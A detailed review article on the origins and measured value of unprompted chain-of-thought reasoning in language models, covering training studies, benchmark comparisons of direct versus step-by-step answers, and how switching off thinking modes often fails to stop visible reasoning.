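The case of text-davinci-002 suggests that instruction tuning doesn't create the habit by itself. The content of the training examples seems to matter more. Google's 2022 Flan collection combined more than 1,800 tasks in several formats, including zero-shot prompts, few-shot prompts and prompts with written reasoning. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the full mixture and on versions with one component removed.

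Removing the reasoning examples lowered zero-shot accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks from 35.8% to 28.8%. On BIG-Bench Hard, accuracy with chain-of-thought prompts fell from 33.9% to 18.2%. Accuracy without those prompts also fell, from 26.2% to 18.2%, so the examples did more than teach a format.

Training on Flan did not make written reasoning the default. Kim and colleagues report that small models, including those trained on Flan, often wrote no reasoning even after the prompt "Let's think step by step". To test these models with chain-of-thought, the team had to require at least eight tokens of reasoning before the answer. Only nine of Flan's tasks came with reasoning, while 1,827 had direct answers, so a model trained on that mixture would probably answer directly.

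To correct the imbalance, Kim and colleagues had OpenAI's Codex write 1.84 million explanations across 1,060 of the tasks. Codex saw the correct answer first, so it had only to explain it. They then trained the Flan models further on these explanations and tested them on BIG-Bench Hard:

| Model | Direct answer | With reasoning | Gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 3B | 37.1% | 34.1% | −3.1 points |
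| After training on explanations | 36.2% | 38.4% | +2.2 points |
| Flan-T5 11B | 41.0% | 38.6% | −2.4 points |
| After training on explanations | 42.6% | 42.2% | −0.4 points |

On multiple-choice tasks, the direct condition compared the probabilities of the options, so the model could not write out reasoning in that part of the baseline. Before the extra training, written reasoning lowered both models' scores. Afterward, it raised the smaller model's score and lowered the larger model's only slightly.

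Kim and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to every training example and used it again in testing, so these models learned to reason when given that phrase. Training on the same solutions without the phrase might well teach models to reason unprompted, but Kim and colleagues did not try this. OpenAI trained ChatGPT on human feedback as well as on examples, and this preference training would also have encouraged unprompted reasoning if raters preferred answers that showed the steps. None of these studies separates the effect of the training examples from that of preference training.

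### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training makes replies like the rewarded ones more likely. For mathematics, the rule can compare the final answer with the known one. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way in 2025, starting directly from DeepSeek-V3-Base, and its replies grew steadily longer during training.

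DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of replies to the same question. Correct replies get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0. A reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model writes eight replies, four with reasoning and four without, and gets three of the reasoned replies and one of the direct replies right. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right reply has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The advantages of the reasoned replies add up to +2 and those of the direct replies to −2. Training would favour reasoning in this example even though the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct.

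Some of the growth in length comes from a bias in GRPO. The algorithm also divides each reply's contribution by its number of tokens, so it penalizes each token of a wrong reply less when the reply is long. With an advantage of −1, the penalty per token is 0.01 in a reply of 100 tokens and 0.001 in a reply of 1,000. Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and trained a small Qwen model again. Its replies still grew as its rewards rose, but they no longer kept growing after the rewards levelled off, and wrong replies became much shorter. The researchers also checked five open-source implementations of PPO, another common algorithm, and found the same length bias in all of them.

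The apparent benefit of reinforcement learning also depends on the baseline. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with each template, and its average score always reached about 40% when the set of questions was suitable. That is a gain of about 32 points over the 7.9% it scored with the R1 template before training, but about 7 points over the 33.1% it scored when given only the question. Much of the 32-point gain comes from recovering an ability that the template had suppressed.

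Llama 2 and the first ChatGPT probably acquired the habit without such rewards, so this kind of training is probably not its original source. The training can make the habit much stronger, though, and the clearest evidence comes from a project meant to prevent that.

### Teaching a model when to reason

Lou, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *AdaCoT*, trained one of ByteDance's internal models to reason only when a question needed it. Another model first labelled each training question by whether it needed reasoning. If it did, the example reply included reasoning before the answer; if not, the reasoning section was left empty. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these examples, then used reinforcement learning to train it on mathematics and later on general questions.

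The mathematics stage trained the model on problems where reasoning nearly always helps, and the model learned to reason on almost every prompt, including those that didn't need it. Lou and colleagues tested it on 1,000 everyday prompts, about half of which needed reasoning by their criteria. Their published precision and recall imply that the model reasoned on about 32% of the prompts before the mathematics stage and about 99% after it.

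They prevented this by training on every token of each reply except the one right after the marker that opens the reasoning section. That token determines whether the section will be empty. With this change, the model reasoned on about 36% of the prompts after the same stage. Wang and Zhou had also found that the first token largely determined which kind of reply would follow.

In the general stage, the reward included separate penalties for leaving out necessary reasoning and for reasoning without need. Changing their sizes changed how often the model reasoned:

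| Version | Penalty for missing reasoning | Penalty for needless reasoning | Share of benchmark replies with reasoning | Average score on 15 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reasons | not applicable | not applicable | 0% | 47.7 |
| Adaptive 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 43.1% | 59.7 |
| Adaptive 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 53.3% | 62.8 |
| Adaptive 4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 67.7% | 64.4 |
| Always reasons | not applicable | not applicable | 100% | 65.0 |

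On real requests from mobile users, Adaptive 2 reasoned only 3.18% of the time and wrote 69% fewer tokens than the version that always reasoned. However, that share counts only reasoning in the reasoning section, so it would miss cases where the model left that section empty and wrote out steps in its visible answer.

Developers can evidently adjust how readily a model reasons, which may help explain why recent models differ so much. When Ariel and colleagues asked models for only the answer to GSM8K questions, Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 76% of its questions, while Alibaba's smaller Qwen3.5-122B-A10B did so for 0.3%. Two other large models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large 3, gave long answers to 41% and 0.3%. Neither size nor release date explains these differences, and developers have not published enough detail about their training to trace the cause.

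### Experiments that would separate the causes

Ariel and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so their results can't show at which stage the habit appeared. A better test would follow one model through its training and give every checkpoint the same questions without asking for reasoning. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Memorised instructions | Unprompted reasoning on kinds of task in the tuning data, and little on equally hard tasks kept out of it |
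| Pretraining | Frequent unprompted reasoning in the base checkpoint |
| Tuning on written solutions | A jump during tuning that grows with the share of solutions in the data |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | A further rise during that stage, spreading to questions outside mathematics |

The base model should have public pretraining data, so that researchers can search it for solutions like those suspected in Qwen's. Base models usually receive plain text, while tuned models receive a chat template. Testing every checkpoint with both formats would keep researchers from mistaking an effect of the template for an effect of training.

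*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) uses part of this design, recording the accuracy and reply length of several base models during fine-tuning on written solutions. Qwen2.5-14B-Base started at 65.7% on MATH-500, with replies averaging about 1,000 tokens. Its accuracy fell to 52.9% after 20 training steps and reached 73.6% after 40. Comparing the starting model with only one later checkpoint could therefore show either a drop or a gain, depending on when that checkpoint was saved. Length and accuracy also aren't enough to identify reasoning, so someone would have to read a sample of the replies and check whether the steps came before the answer.

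The same model's score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, fell from 49.0% to 35.4% over those 40 steps. Training on solutions might therefore increase the reasoning in a baseline that requests only the answer, both by making the model more inclined to reason and by making it worse at following that request. Testing each checkpoint with the question alone and again with a request for only the answer would help separate these effects.

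## 2024–2025: the measured benefit of asking for steps shrinks

Once chat models reasoned by default, researchers began to ask whether prompting them to reason was still worthwhile. Two influential studies suggested that it often isn't. In *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), Sprague, Yin and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought helps mainly with mathematics and logic. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues found that the gains were rarely worth the extra time.

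### Gains across 110 papers

Sprague and colleagues started with all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning and language processing. They kept the 110 that compared chain-of-thought with a direct answer on the same model and dataset, which gave them 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. If a paper tried several prompts, they used the best result for each method.

Chain-of-thought raised average accuracy by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. In the other eleven categories, including commonsense, translation and text classification, average accuracy was 56.8% with chain-of-thought and 56.1% without it. Several of the tasks in these categories that did benefit also involved calculation. For example, a BIG-Bench Hard task about following directions mostly requires the model to count steps.

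The papers used different methods to get direct answers, so some of these baselines probably contain reasoning. If other models behaved like ChatGPT, which reasoned unprompted more readily on arithmetic than on most other tasks, this would affect mathematics most. The true gain in mathematics would then be larger than 12.3 points, and the gap between mathematics and the other categories would be wider than it appears.

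### Fourteen models on twenty datasets

Sprague and colleagues also ran their own tests, using zero-shot prompts on 14 models and 20 datasets. These are the averages by type of question:

| Type of question | Direct answer | Zero-shot CoT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% | +27.6 points |
| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% | +10.9 points |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | +4.2 points |
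| Soft reasoning (such as murder mysteries) | 58.3% | 60.3% | +2.0 points |
| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | +0.9 points |

The mathematics category includes GPQA, where every model scored between 18% and 28% with either prompt. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so these scores can't show whether reasoning helps. On the other three mathematics datasets, the average gain was about 37 points.

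Because models like ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 reason by default, the team adjusted their prompts until the direct replies were short. For CommonsenseQA, the prompt included "Only write the answer" and specified a format. They then measured how far into each reply the answer began. On GSM8K, it began after 22 to 37 characters on average, depending on the model, which is enough for "The final answer is" but not for much working. With chain-of-thought, it began after 437 to 1,048 characters.

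These averages suggest that the direct replies rarely included reasoning before the answer. GPT-4o's answers began after an average of 28 characters in the direct condition and 1,035 with chain-of-thought. If even 5% of its direct replies had contained reasoning of the usual length, the direct average would have been nearly 80 characters. Llama 3.1 70B also averaged 28 characters, although Ariel and colleagues often got long answers from it with a different request. Some of those answers may have given the result before the explanation, but the wording of the request probably mattered too.

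Answer extraction distorted some results. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 74.9% to 68.5% on CommonsenseQA when it wrote out steps, but 8.6% of those replies had no answer the team's software could extract, compared with 1.1% of its direct replies. That difference is large enough to account for the whole loss. The same problem made gains in mathematics look too small. Llama 3.1 70B scored 85.6% on GSM8K with zero-shot CoT, but 10.5% of its replies had no extractable answer.

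### The equals sign on MMLU

MMLU covers many subjects, so an average gain on it could come from any of them. Sprague and colleagues split the results by whether the question or the model's reasoning contained an equals sign, which usually indicates mathematics. They found this marker by training a simple classifier on the words in questions and replies, and the equals sign alone worked as well as the classifier.

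About 10% of MMLU questions fell into the equals-sign group. These questions accounted for 94% of Llama 3.1 70B's gain from chain-of-thought. The paper's summary reports "as much as 95%", but the share ranged from 9.8% for Llama 2 7B to 100% for Qwen 2 7B, with a median of about 62%. GPT-4o gained roughly 23 points on the equals-sign group and 2 points on the other questions. Because the other questions made up nine-tenths of the test, they still contributed over 40% of its total gain.

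The pattern was clearer on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. About 40% of its questions fell into the equals-sign group, and these accounted for a median of 89% of the gain.

To find out why calculation benefits so much, the team separated planning from execution. They had models write a Python program as a plan for each GSM8K problem, then compared ways of getting from the plan to an answer. Llama 3.1 70B scored 39.1% when it answered directly and 42.2% when it wrote a plan and then answered at once. It scored 94.7% when it wrote a plan and then worked through it step by step.

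The plan alone barely helped, so most of the benefit came from writing down intermediate results, as the theory of transformer depth would predict. A Python interpreter did about as well as the model's own steps on GSM8K and much better on a version with larger numbers (68.0% against 49.7%).

### GPQA Diamond, 25 times per question

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 questions from GPQA. Meincke and colleagues gave each question to eight models 25 times in each of three conditions:

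- Direct answer: "Answer directly without any explanation or thinking. Just provide the answer."
- Step by step: "Think step by step."
- Default: the question with no added instruction, and no required format for the answer.

Three of the models have built-in reasoning, which they do before they reply. These are the gains in average accuracy from the step-by-step prompt over the request for a direct answer:

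| Model | Built-in reasoning | Gain over direct-answer request |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | no | +13.5 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | +11.7 points |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | no | between 4.4 and 11.7 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | no | +4.4 points (not significant) |
| o4-mini | yes | +3.1 points |
| o3-mini | yes | +2.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes | −3.3 points |

The step-by-step prompt made the models without built-in reasoning take 35% to 600% longer, an increase of about 5 to 15 seconds. The reasoning models took 20% to 80% longer, an increase of about 10 to 20 seconds.

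The gains over the default prompt were smaller. Most models wrote some brief reasoning by default, and Meincke and colleagues report that asking these models for steps "had little impact". Chen and colleagues had found the same pattern with ChatGPT on GSM8K two years earlier. Meincke and colleagues' default condition also dropped the formatting rule, so some of the difference between their two baselines may come from formatting rather than reasoning.

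Running each question 25 times also showed how consistent the models were. A model with a 98% chance of answering a question correctly has a 60% chance of getting it right all 25 times, but a model with a 95% chance has only a 28% chance of doing so. A small increase in errors on easy questions therefore greatly reduces the share of questions a model always gets right. Compared with the direct-answer request, the step-by-step prompt raised that share by 10.1 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share fell by 17.2 points, or 34 questions, even though average accuracy rose.

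Written reasoning therefore helped Gemini 1.5 Pro with hard questions but occasionally made it miss questions it would otherwise have got right. A direct answer to a multiple-choice question is only a few tokens long, whereas a chain of reasoning gives the model many more chances to make a mistake. Asking for a direct answer could be better for someone who needs the same correct answer every time.

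The small gains for the reasoning models are weak evidence about the value of reasoning. These models had probably already reasoned before giving their "direct" answers, so the comparison measures only the added effect of asking for reasoning.

### Tasks that get worse with written steps

Psychologists have found that people do worse on some tasks when they put their thoughts into words. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) adapted six of these tasks for language models, including some that also accept images. Chain-of-thought made the models much worse at three of the six.

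In one task, a model is given 15 strings of letters that follow a hidden set of rules and has to classify a new string as following them or not. Half of the new strings do, and the other half have one letter changed, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4% with chain-of-thought. One of its replies described all the example strings as having seven letters, although several were shorter, and rejected a valid string for having six. Accuracy also fell in seven of the other eight comparisons, by between 1.8 points for Llama 3 8B and 36.3 points for OpenAI's o1-preview. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a small, non-significant gain.

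Another task was to find a person's face among five similar ones. All six models tested did worse with chain-of-thought, although the loss was not significant for one. GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2%.

The third task shows most clearly how reasoning can mislead a model. The model must learn which of ten vehicles are for warm climates and which for cold. One feature, such as whether the vehicle drives on glaciers, gives the right answer for 80% of them, and the number plate identifies each vehicle exactly. The model goes through the list repeatedly, with feedback after each guess, until it gets every vehicle right or has made 15 passes. GPT-4o needed 2.9 passes on average when it answered directly and 12.5 with chain-of-thought. With chain-of-thought, it levelled off at about eight correct vehicles out of ten, the score it would get by relying on the 80% feature alone. When strongly prompted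 to match number plates, it did as well with chain-of-thought as with direct answers.

Results on the other three tasks were mixed. GPT-4o became much better at spotting logical contradictions, rising from 53.2% to 93.9% on one dataset. Llama 3.1 70B did worse at choosing the best apartment from long descriptions, mainly because it often gave no final answer after reasoning.

Liu, Geng and colleagues chose tasks where they expected written reasoning to hurt performance, so their results show that it can but not how often it does. Unprompted reasoning in the baseline can't explain the losses on the letter-string and face tasks, because the team limited direct answers to 10 tokens. In any case, reasoning in a baseline makes the two conditions more alike, so it normally shrinks a loss just as it shrinks a gain, and would not turn a gain into a loss.

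More recent studies report similar problems with thinking modes:

- *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that Qwen3.6-27B did better on some character-level tasks, such as recognising palindromes, with its thinking mode off. Gemma 4 31B did about equally well either way on four tasks where it was already close to a perfect score.
- *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended thinking helped with questions about social intent but hurt on some trick questions, where the model's first answer was sometimes right.
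- *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning went along with more failures on questions about what other people believe. Limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the problem, which suggests that the length itself did some of the damage.

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a common pattern in which accuracy first rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer.

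### Redundant, or hidden by the baseline

The gains may have shrunk because newer models need written steps less than older ones did, and because the steps hurt performance on some tasks. Or written steps may help as much as ever, but models now write them in the baseline too. Under either explanation, adding "Think step by step" to an ordinary prompt should do little. The explanations differ on how well a model should perform when it can't write any steps, which matters to anyone who wants shorter answers to save time or money.

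Sprague and colleagues' mathematics results are useful here because their direct answers contained so little reasoning:

| Model | GSM8K, direct → CoT | MATH, direct → CoT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.5 → 85.4 (+66.9) | 13.8 → 47.2 (+33.4) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.0 → 85.6 (+48.6) | 22.8 → 64.4 (+41.6) |
| GPT-4o | 58.8 → 95.8 (+37.0) | 35.2 → 73.3 (+38.1) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.2 → 96.1 (+33.9) | 34.6 → 63.8 (+29.2) |

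The GSM8K results support the idea that written steps are becoming redundant. The two strongest models gained about half as much from chain-of-thought as Llama 3.1 8B did, because they could solve many more problems without it and were close to the maximum score with it. Some of their direct accuracy may come from memorised answers, since these benchmarks are public, but memorisation would also make written steps less necessary.

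On MATH, where scores were further from the maximum, the gains from written steps show no such decline. Even on GSM8K, GPT-4o's gain of 37 points is close to the 39 points that Wei and colleagues measured for PaLM 540B in 2022. GPT-4o's accuracy was about 40 points higher than PaLM 540B's both with and without written steps. The prompts differed, so the comparison is rough, but it counts against the claim that written reasoning had lost its value for mathematics by 2024.

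On commonsense questions, by contrast, the models' direct answers were short, and chain-of-thought still added less than one point on average. The baseline therefore can't already include much of the benefit of written steps, so the steps seem unnecessary for most of these questions. Written steps also made the models worse on letter strings and faces, which further supports the first reading.

Meincke and colleagues' results fit the hidden-baseline reading better, at least for the models without built-in reasoning. These models scored 4 to 14 points lower when asked for a direct answer than with the step-by-step prompt, which suggests that written steps still helped them. The true effect of leaving out the steps may be larger if some of the direct answers contained reasoning.

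An evaluator can decide between the two readings for a given model and task by measuring the gain from the step-by-step prompt over both a requested and a forced baseline. If steps are redundant, the gain will be small over both. If the baseline hides their benefit, the gain will be small over the requested baseline but large over the forced one. If steps do harm, the forced baseline will score highest. The questions have to be hard enough that the model doesn't already score near 100%.

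Ariel and colleagues made this comparison in November 2026, but it isn't possible for every model. Liu, Geng and colleagues could not turn off o1-preview's reasoning, so they compared the model with GPT-4o. The 36-point loss they report for o1-preview on the letter strings therefore combines the effect of reasoning with that of any other differences between the two models.

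## 2025–2026: switching reasoning off does not stop it

Unlike o1-preview, many models have a thinking mode that the user can switch on or off. Switching it off does not guarantee an evaluator direct answers, because the setting controls only the separate block where the model reasons before replying. With thinking off, that block is empty or absent, but the model can still work through the problem in the reply itself.

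Developers usually build both modes into one model by fine-tuning it on two kinds of example. The first kind pairs a prompt marker that turns thinking on with a reply that has a filled reasoning block, while the second pairs a marker that turns thinking off with a reply that lacks the reasoning. The model's behavior with thinking off therefore depends on what the second kind of reply contains and how well the model learned to distinguish the two kinds.

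### Reasoning outside the block

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which has both modes, with the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no thinking mode. One of their three benchmarks was AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for high-school students. These are the accuracies and average reply lengths:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Qwen3-8B, thinking on |
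|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 59.9%, 703 tokens | 82.9%, 958 tokens | 92.8%, 4,384 tokens |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7%, 1,729 tokens | 24.0%, 4,062 tokens | 63.3%, 11,395 tokens |
| GPQA | 30.2%, 775 tokens | 47.9%, 1,365 tokens | 59.1%, 7,451 tokens |

The team also counted words such as "wait" and "hmm", which often mark a change of mind. On MATH-500, switching thinking off cut their number from 83,703 to 646, but the replies were still long. A language model used as a judge found reasoning in 92% to 100% of the thinking-off replies from three Qwen3 models.

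Wang and colleagues treat Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a model that does not reason, partly because it never wrote "wait". However, a 703-token reply to a mathematics problem almost certainly contains a worked solution, so counting uses of "wait" is a better test for second thoughts than for reasoning. The one prompt they print in full asks the model to reason step by step. If the benchmark prompts did the same, the results show that the off setting does not override a request to reason, which is a weaker finding than unprompted reasoning.

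Their training experiment gives better evidence of a leak between the modes. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 80,000 examples each: one on only thinking replies, one on only no-thinking replies, and one on a mixture. With thinking off, the mixed copy averaged 2,971 tokens on MATH-500 and scored 77.4%, while the copy trained only on no-thinking replies averaged 430 tokens and scored 53.1%. The leak was much smaller on AIME 2024, where the two copies averaged 854 and 583 tokens, respectively.

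Developers can reduce the reasoning that still appears when thinking is off. Replies in this mode became shorter when researchers used more training data, raised the share of no-thinking examples, or taught the model to reason before introducing the no-thinking mode. A recipe with 140,000 examples and two training phases cut the average reply on MATH-500 from 1,086 tokens to 586, while accuracy stayed at about 63%.

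With thinking off, accuracy on the science and mathematics part of MMLU fell from 81.0% to 60.6% under Wang and colleagues' recipe, as the average reply shrank from 2,014 tokens to 957. These results do not support their conclusion that the recipe preserves accuracy. The leaked reasoning had probably added about 20 points to what looked like a no-thinking score.

### Six models under six settings

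In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied the off setting more directly by examining what models write before the answer. They tested three Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini-3-Flash. Their benchmarks included yes-or-no questions (BoolQ and StrategyQA), multiple-choice questions (MMLU and MMLU-Pro) and open-ended problems (GSM8K and MATH). In every prompt, they asked for the final answer in a box.

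| Setting | Thinking mode | What the researchers added |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking on | on | nothing |
| Thinking off | off | nothing |
| Step by step | off | "Think step by step." |
| Soft request | off | Permission for a very short lead-in, but no explanation |
| Strict request | off | "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." |
| Prefilled answer | off | The start of the reply: "The answer is" and an open box |

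Gemini-3-Flash was a partial exception, because its lowest setting is "minimal" and the researchers did not count that as fully off.

They used two main measures. The answer-only rate is the share of replies that contain a usable final answer and nothing else. The explicit inference rate is the share in which the text before the answer includes at least one step towards it, such as doing a calculation, making a comparison or ruling out an option. For 42 + 79, "Let me think about this. The answer should be 121" contains no inference, but "40 + 70 = 110 and 2 + 9 = 11" does. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judge the texts without showing it the final answer, the name of the model being tested or the setting.

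To check GPT-5.5's labels, the team sampled 600 replies from the thinking-off and strict settings. Of these, 198 had no text before the answer, and five people independently labelled the other 402. On average, the annotators' labels for explicit inference matched GPT-5.5's in 98.8% of the 600 replies. The empty replies count as automatic agreement, so agreement on the 402 that people read was about 98.2%. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, gave nearly the same overall rates.

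The answer-only rate matched a manual check in 565 of the 600 replies. The other 35 differed because the rate also requires the final answer to be in the right format.

### Thinking off, by type of answer

These are the explicit inference rates across all models:

| Setting | Yes or no | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 5.15% | 45.57% | 99.69% |
| Strict request | 0.12% | 5.39% | 62.00% |

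Switching thinking off nearly eliminated visible reasoning on yes-or-no questions but had almost no effect on whether models reasoned on open-ended ones. With thinking off, 99.9% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's replies to open-ended questions still contained explicit inference.

This difference can reverse which tasks seem to benefit from chain-of-thought. With thinking off, adding "Think step by step" changed the three Qwen models' accuracy on GSM8K and MATH by between −1.0 and +0.8 points. On StrategyQA, where most of their baseline replies contained only the answer, the same instruction raised accuracy by 3.5 to 5.4 points. An evaluator who treated the thinking-off setting as a direct-answer baseline would conclude that written reasoning helps these models with yes-or-no trivia but not with mathematics.

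Multiple-choice tests fall in between, so a gain averaged over mixed benchmarks combines results that are distorted by different amounts. The gain on open-ended questions is the most likely to be understated.

### Models that ignored the strict request

The strict request cut explicit inference on open-ended tasks from 99.69% to 62.00%. Accuracy fell by about 15 points on average for the five models whose thinking mode switches off completely. Neither average describes a typical model. The smaller two Qwen models answered the full benchmarks while the others answered samples, so those two supplied 61% of the open-ended replies behind the 62.00%. The accuracy loss came almost entirely from models that followed the instruction:

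| Model | GSM8K, answer-only rate | GSM8K, change in accuracy | MATH, answer-only rate | MATH, change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | +0.1 points | 2.0% | +0.5 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.2% | −49.0 points | 26.8% | −6.2 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.5% | +0.9 points | 1.2% | −1.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.8% | −25.1 points | 60.9% | −16.9 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | −22.7 points | 99.8% | −28.5 points |

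The rates are for the strict request, and the changes are relative to thinking off. Averaged over both benchmarks, three models lost 21 to 28 points. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B kept reasoning and lost almost nothing.

Unprompted reasoning can distort a comparison between two models. On GSM8K, Qwen3-32B scored 44.4% with the strict request and 94.2% with "Think step by step", a gain of 49.8 points, while Qwen3-4B scored 90.0% and 90.1%. The smaller model still appears to need written steps, because when the researchers prefilled the answer, it got only 18.6% of open-ended questions right, compared with 33.6% for Qwen3-32B.

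Qwen3-32B scored 66.1% on MATH with the strict request but only 36.9% with the soft one, so the soft request unexpectedly seems to have suppressed more reasoning. Using a similarity score as a third measure, Lei and colleagues found that the text before the answer was much less related to the question with the soft request.

Gemini-3-Flash behaved differently from the rest. With the strict request, its accuracy rose by 11.0 points on GSM8K and 12.6 on MATH. Better formatting may explain some of the increase, since about 13% of its replies across the first five settings had no usable answer box. Its answer-only rate with the strict request was 0% on every benchmark, even for yes-or-no questions. This rate may be a poor measure of the visible text, because Lei and colleagues counted any sign of hidden reasoning as a violation. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, the interface attaches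 an encrypted record to every thinking step, even when the model does very little reasoning.

### Starting the reply for the model

Prefilling puts the answer before any visible reasoning. Lei and colleagues tried it on the three Qwen models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, since they could not confirm that the OpenAI and Google models would continue a reply that someone else had begun. These are the four models' average accuracies:

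| Type of answer | Thinking off | Strict request | Prefilled answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 83.85% | 83.93% | 74.66% |
| Multiple choice | 77.68% | 72.68% | 59.93% |
| Open-ended | 83.78% | 71.60% | 32.76% |

The open-ended loss of 51 points is more than four times the loss from the strict request. The researchers scored only the first box, so later corrections did not count. They let the replies continue, however, and Qwen3-4B went on to write explicit inferences in 98.9% of its open-ended replies. Over all six benchmarks, it later boxed a different answer in 17.9% of its replies. Some reasoning also appeared inside the first box. In one GSM8K reply, Qwen3-235B wrote "170 + 23 - 20 - 13 = 160" there. A short token limit, like the one in Ariel and colleagues' forced baseline, leaves less room for such reasoning.

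Formatting problems account for some of the losses. About a third of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's first boxes were empty, unclosed or otherwise unusable, and these counted as wrong. In one case, the model left the box empty and then wrote that the answer was no because Hawaii is a state. These failures probably explain much of the average loss on yes-or-no questions, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 56.0%. They cannot explain the result on open-ended questions, because the Qwen models averaged 30.9% there with only two unusable boxes among some 17,000 replies.

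The answer prefix has this effect only when it starts the model's own reply. In a separate test, the researchers put it at the end of the user's message, and the models behaved much as they did with thinking off. Qwen3-32B scored 93.6% on GSM8K, compared with 93.4% without the prefix, and none of its replies contained only the answer.

### The same questions in three formats

GSM8K differs from BoolQ in subject, difficulty and answer format. To separate the effect of format from the other two, Lei and colleagues took multiple-choice questions with numerical answers from MMLU and MMLU-Pro and rewrote them in two other formats. One question gives the diagonal of a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide and asks for the area. The yes-or-no version asks whether 50 is the correct answer, and the open-ended version removes the options.

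These are the results for Qwen3-32B. The first three columns of figures are for thinking off:

| Format | Explicit inference | Answer only | Accuracy | Accuracy with strict request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 36.90% | 62.5% | 78.9% | 69.6% |
| Multiple choice | 86.95% | 10.5% | 77.8% | 52.9% |
| Open-ended | 90.14% | 0.0% | 52.6% | 40.4% |

Format matters, because the model reasoned far less often when it only had to check a proposed answer. But multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions differed by only about 3 points in explicit inference, compared with 54 points between the multiple-choice and open-ended benchmarks. Most of the 54-point gap therefore probably comes from the questions themselves. Many MMLU questions test knowledge, and models tend to answer these directly.

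With thinking off, Qwen3-32B showed explicit inference on 59.7% of MMLU's science and mathematics questions and 4.1% of its humanities questions. All of its replies in sociology contained only the answer, while none of its replies in college mathematics did.

Accuracy is hard to compare between formats, since guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right and removing the options can make a question harder for other reasons. Comparing the two settings within one format is easier. The strict request lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 25 points on the multiple-choice version, but by only 2.1 points on MMLU as a whole. The average score on a multiple-choice benchmark can therefore change little even when accuracy on its calculation questions falls sharply.

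A benchmark's format is not enough to predict how much reasoning its baseline contains, because two models can also differ completely on the same subject in the same format. On MMLU's 895 questions about moral scenarios, with thinking off, Qwen3-32B always gave only the answer and Qwen3-4B never did. The strict request lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 55.6% to 36.5%, but Qwen3-32B's only from 58.8% to 58.2%.

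### Which flagship models still have an off setting

Developers have been removing the option to switch off reasoning in their strongest models. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, OpenAI's models before GPT-5.1 did not accept a reasoning effort of "none", while GPT-5.1 used it by default. OpenAI has since dropped "none" for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol and recommends "low" instead, according to its *Using GPT-6*. Anthropic's *Thinking* lists the current settings for Claude models.

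| Developer and date | Thinking always on | Off setting available |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-5.6 |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5, except at the two highest effort levels |
| Google, September 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro | None among the Gemini 3 models; some accept "minimal" |

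Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejects the ordinary off setting, but at high effort or below it accepts another setting that removes thinking before the reply. Without tools, its response then contains only text, so this setting works as an off switch on an ordinary benchmark. Tinfoil, a company that hosts models, also lists two open-weight models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, as always using reasoning. Ariel and colleagues could still switch off the reasoning mode of Qwen4-Max, the commercial flagship they tested.

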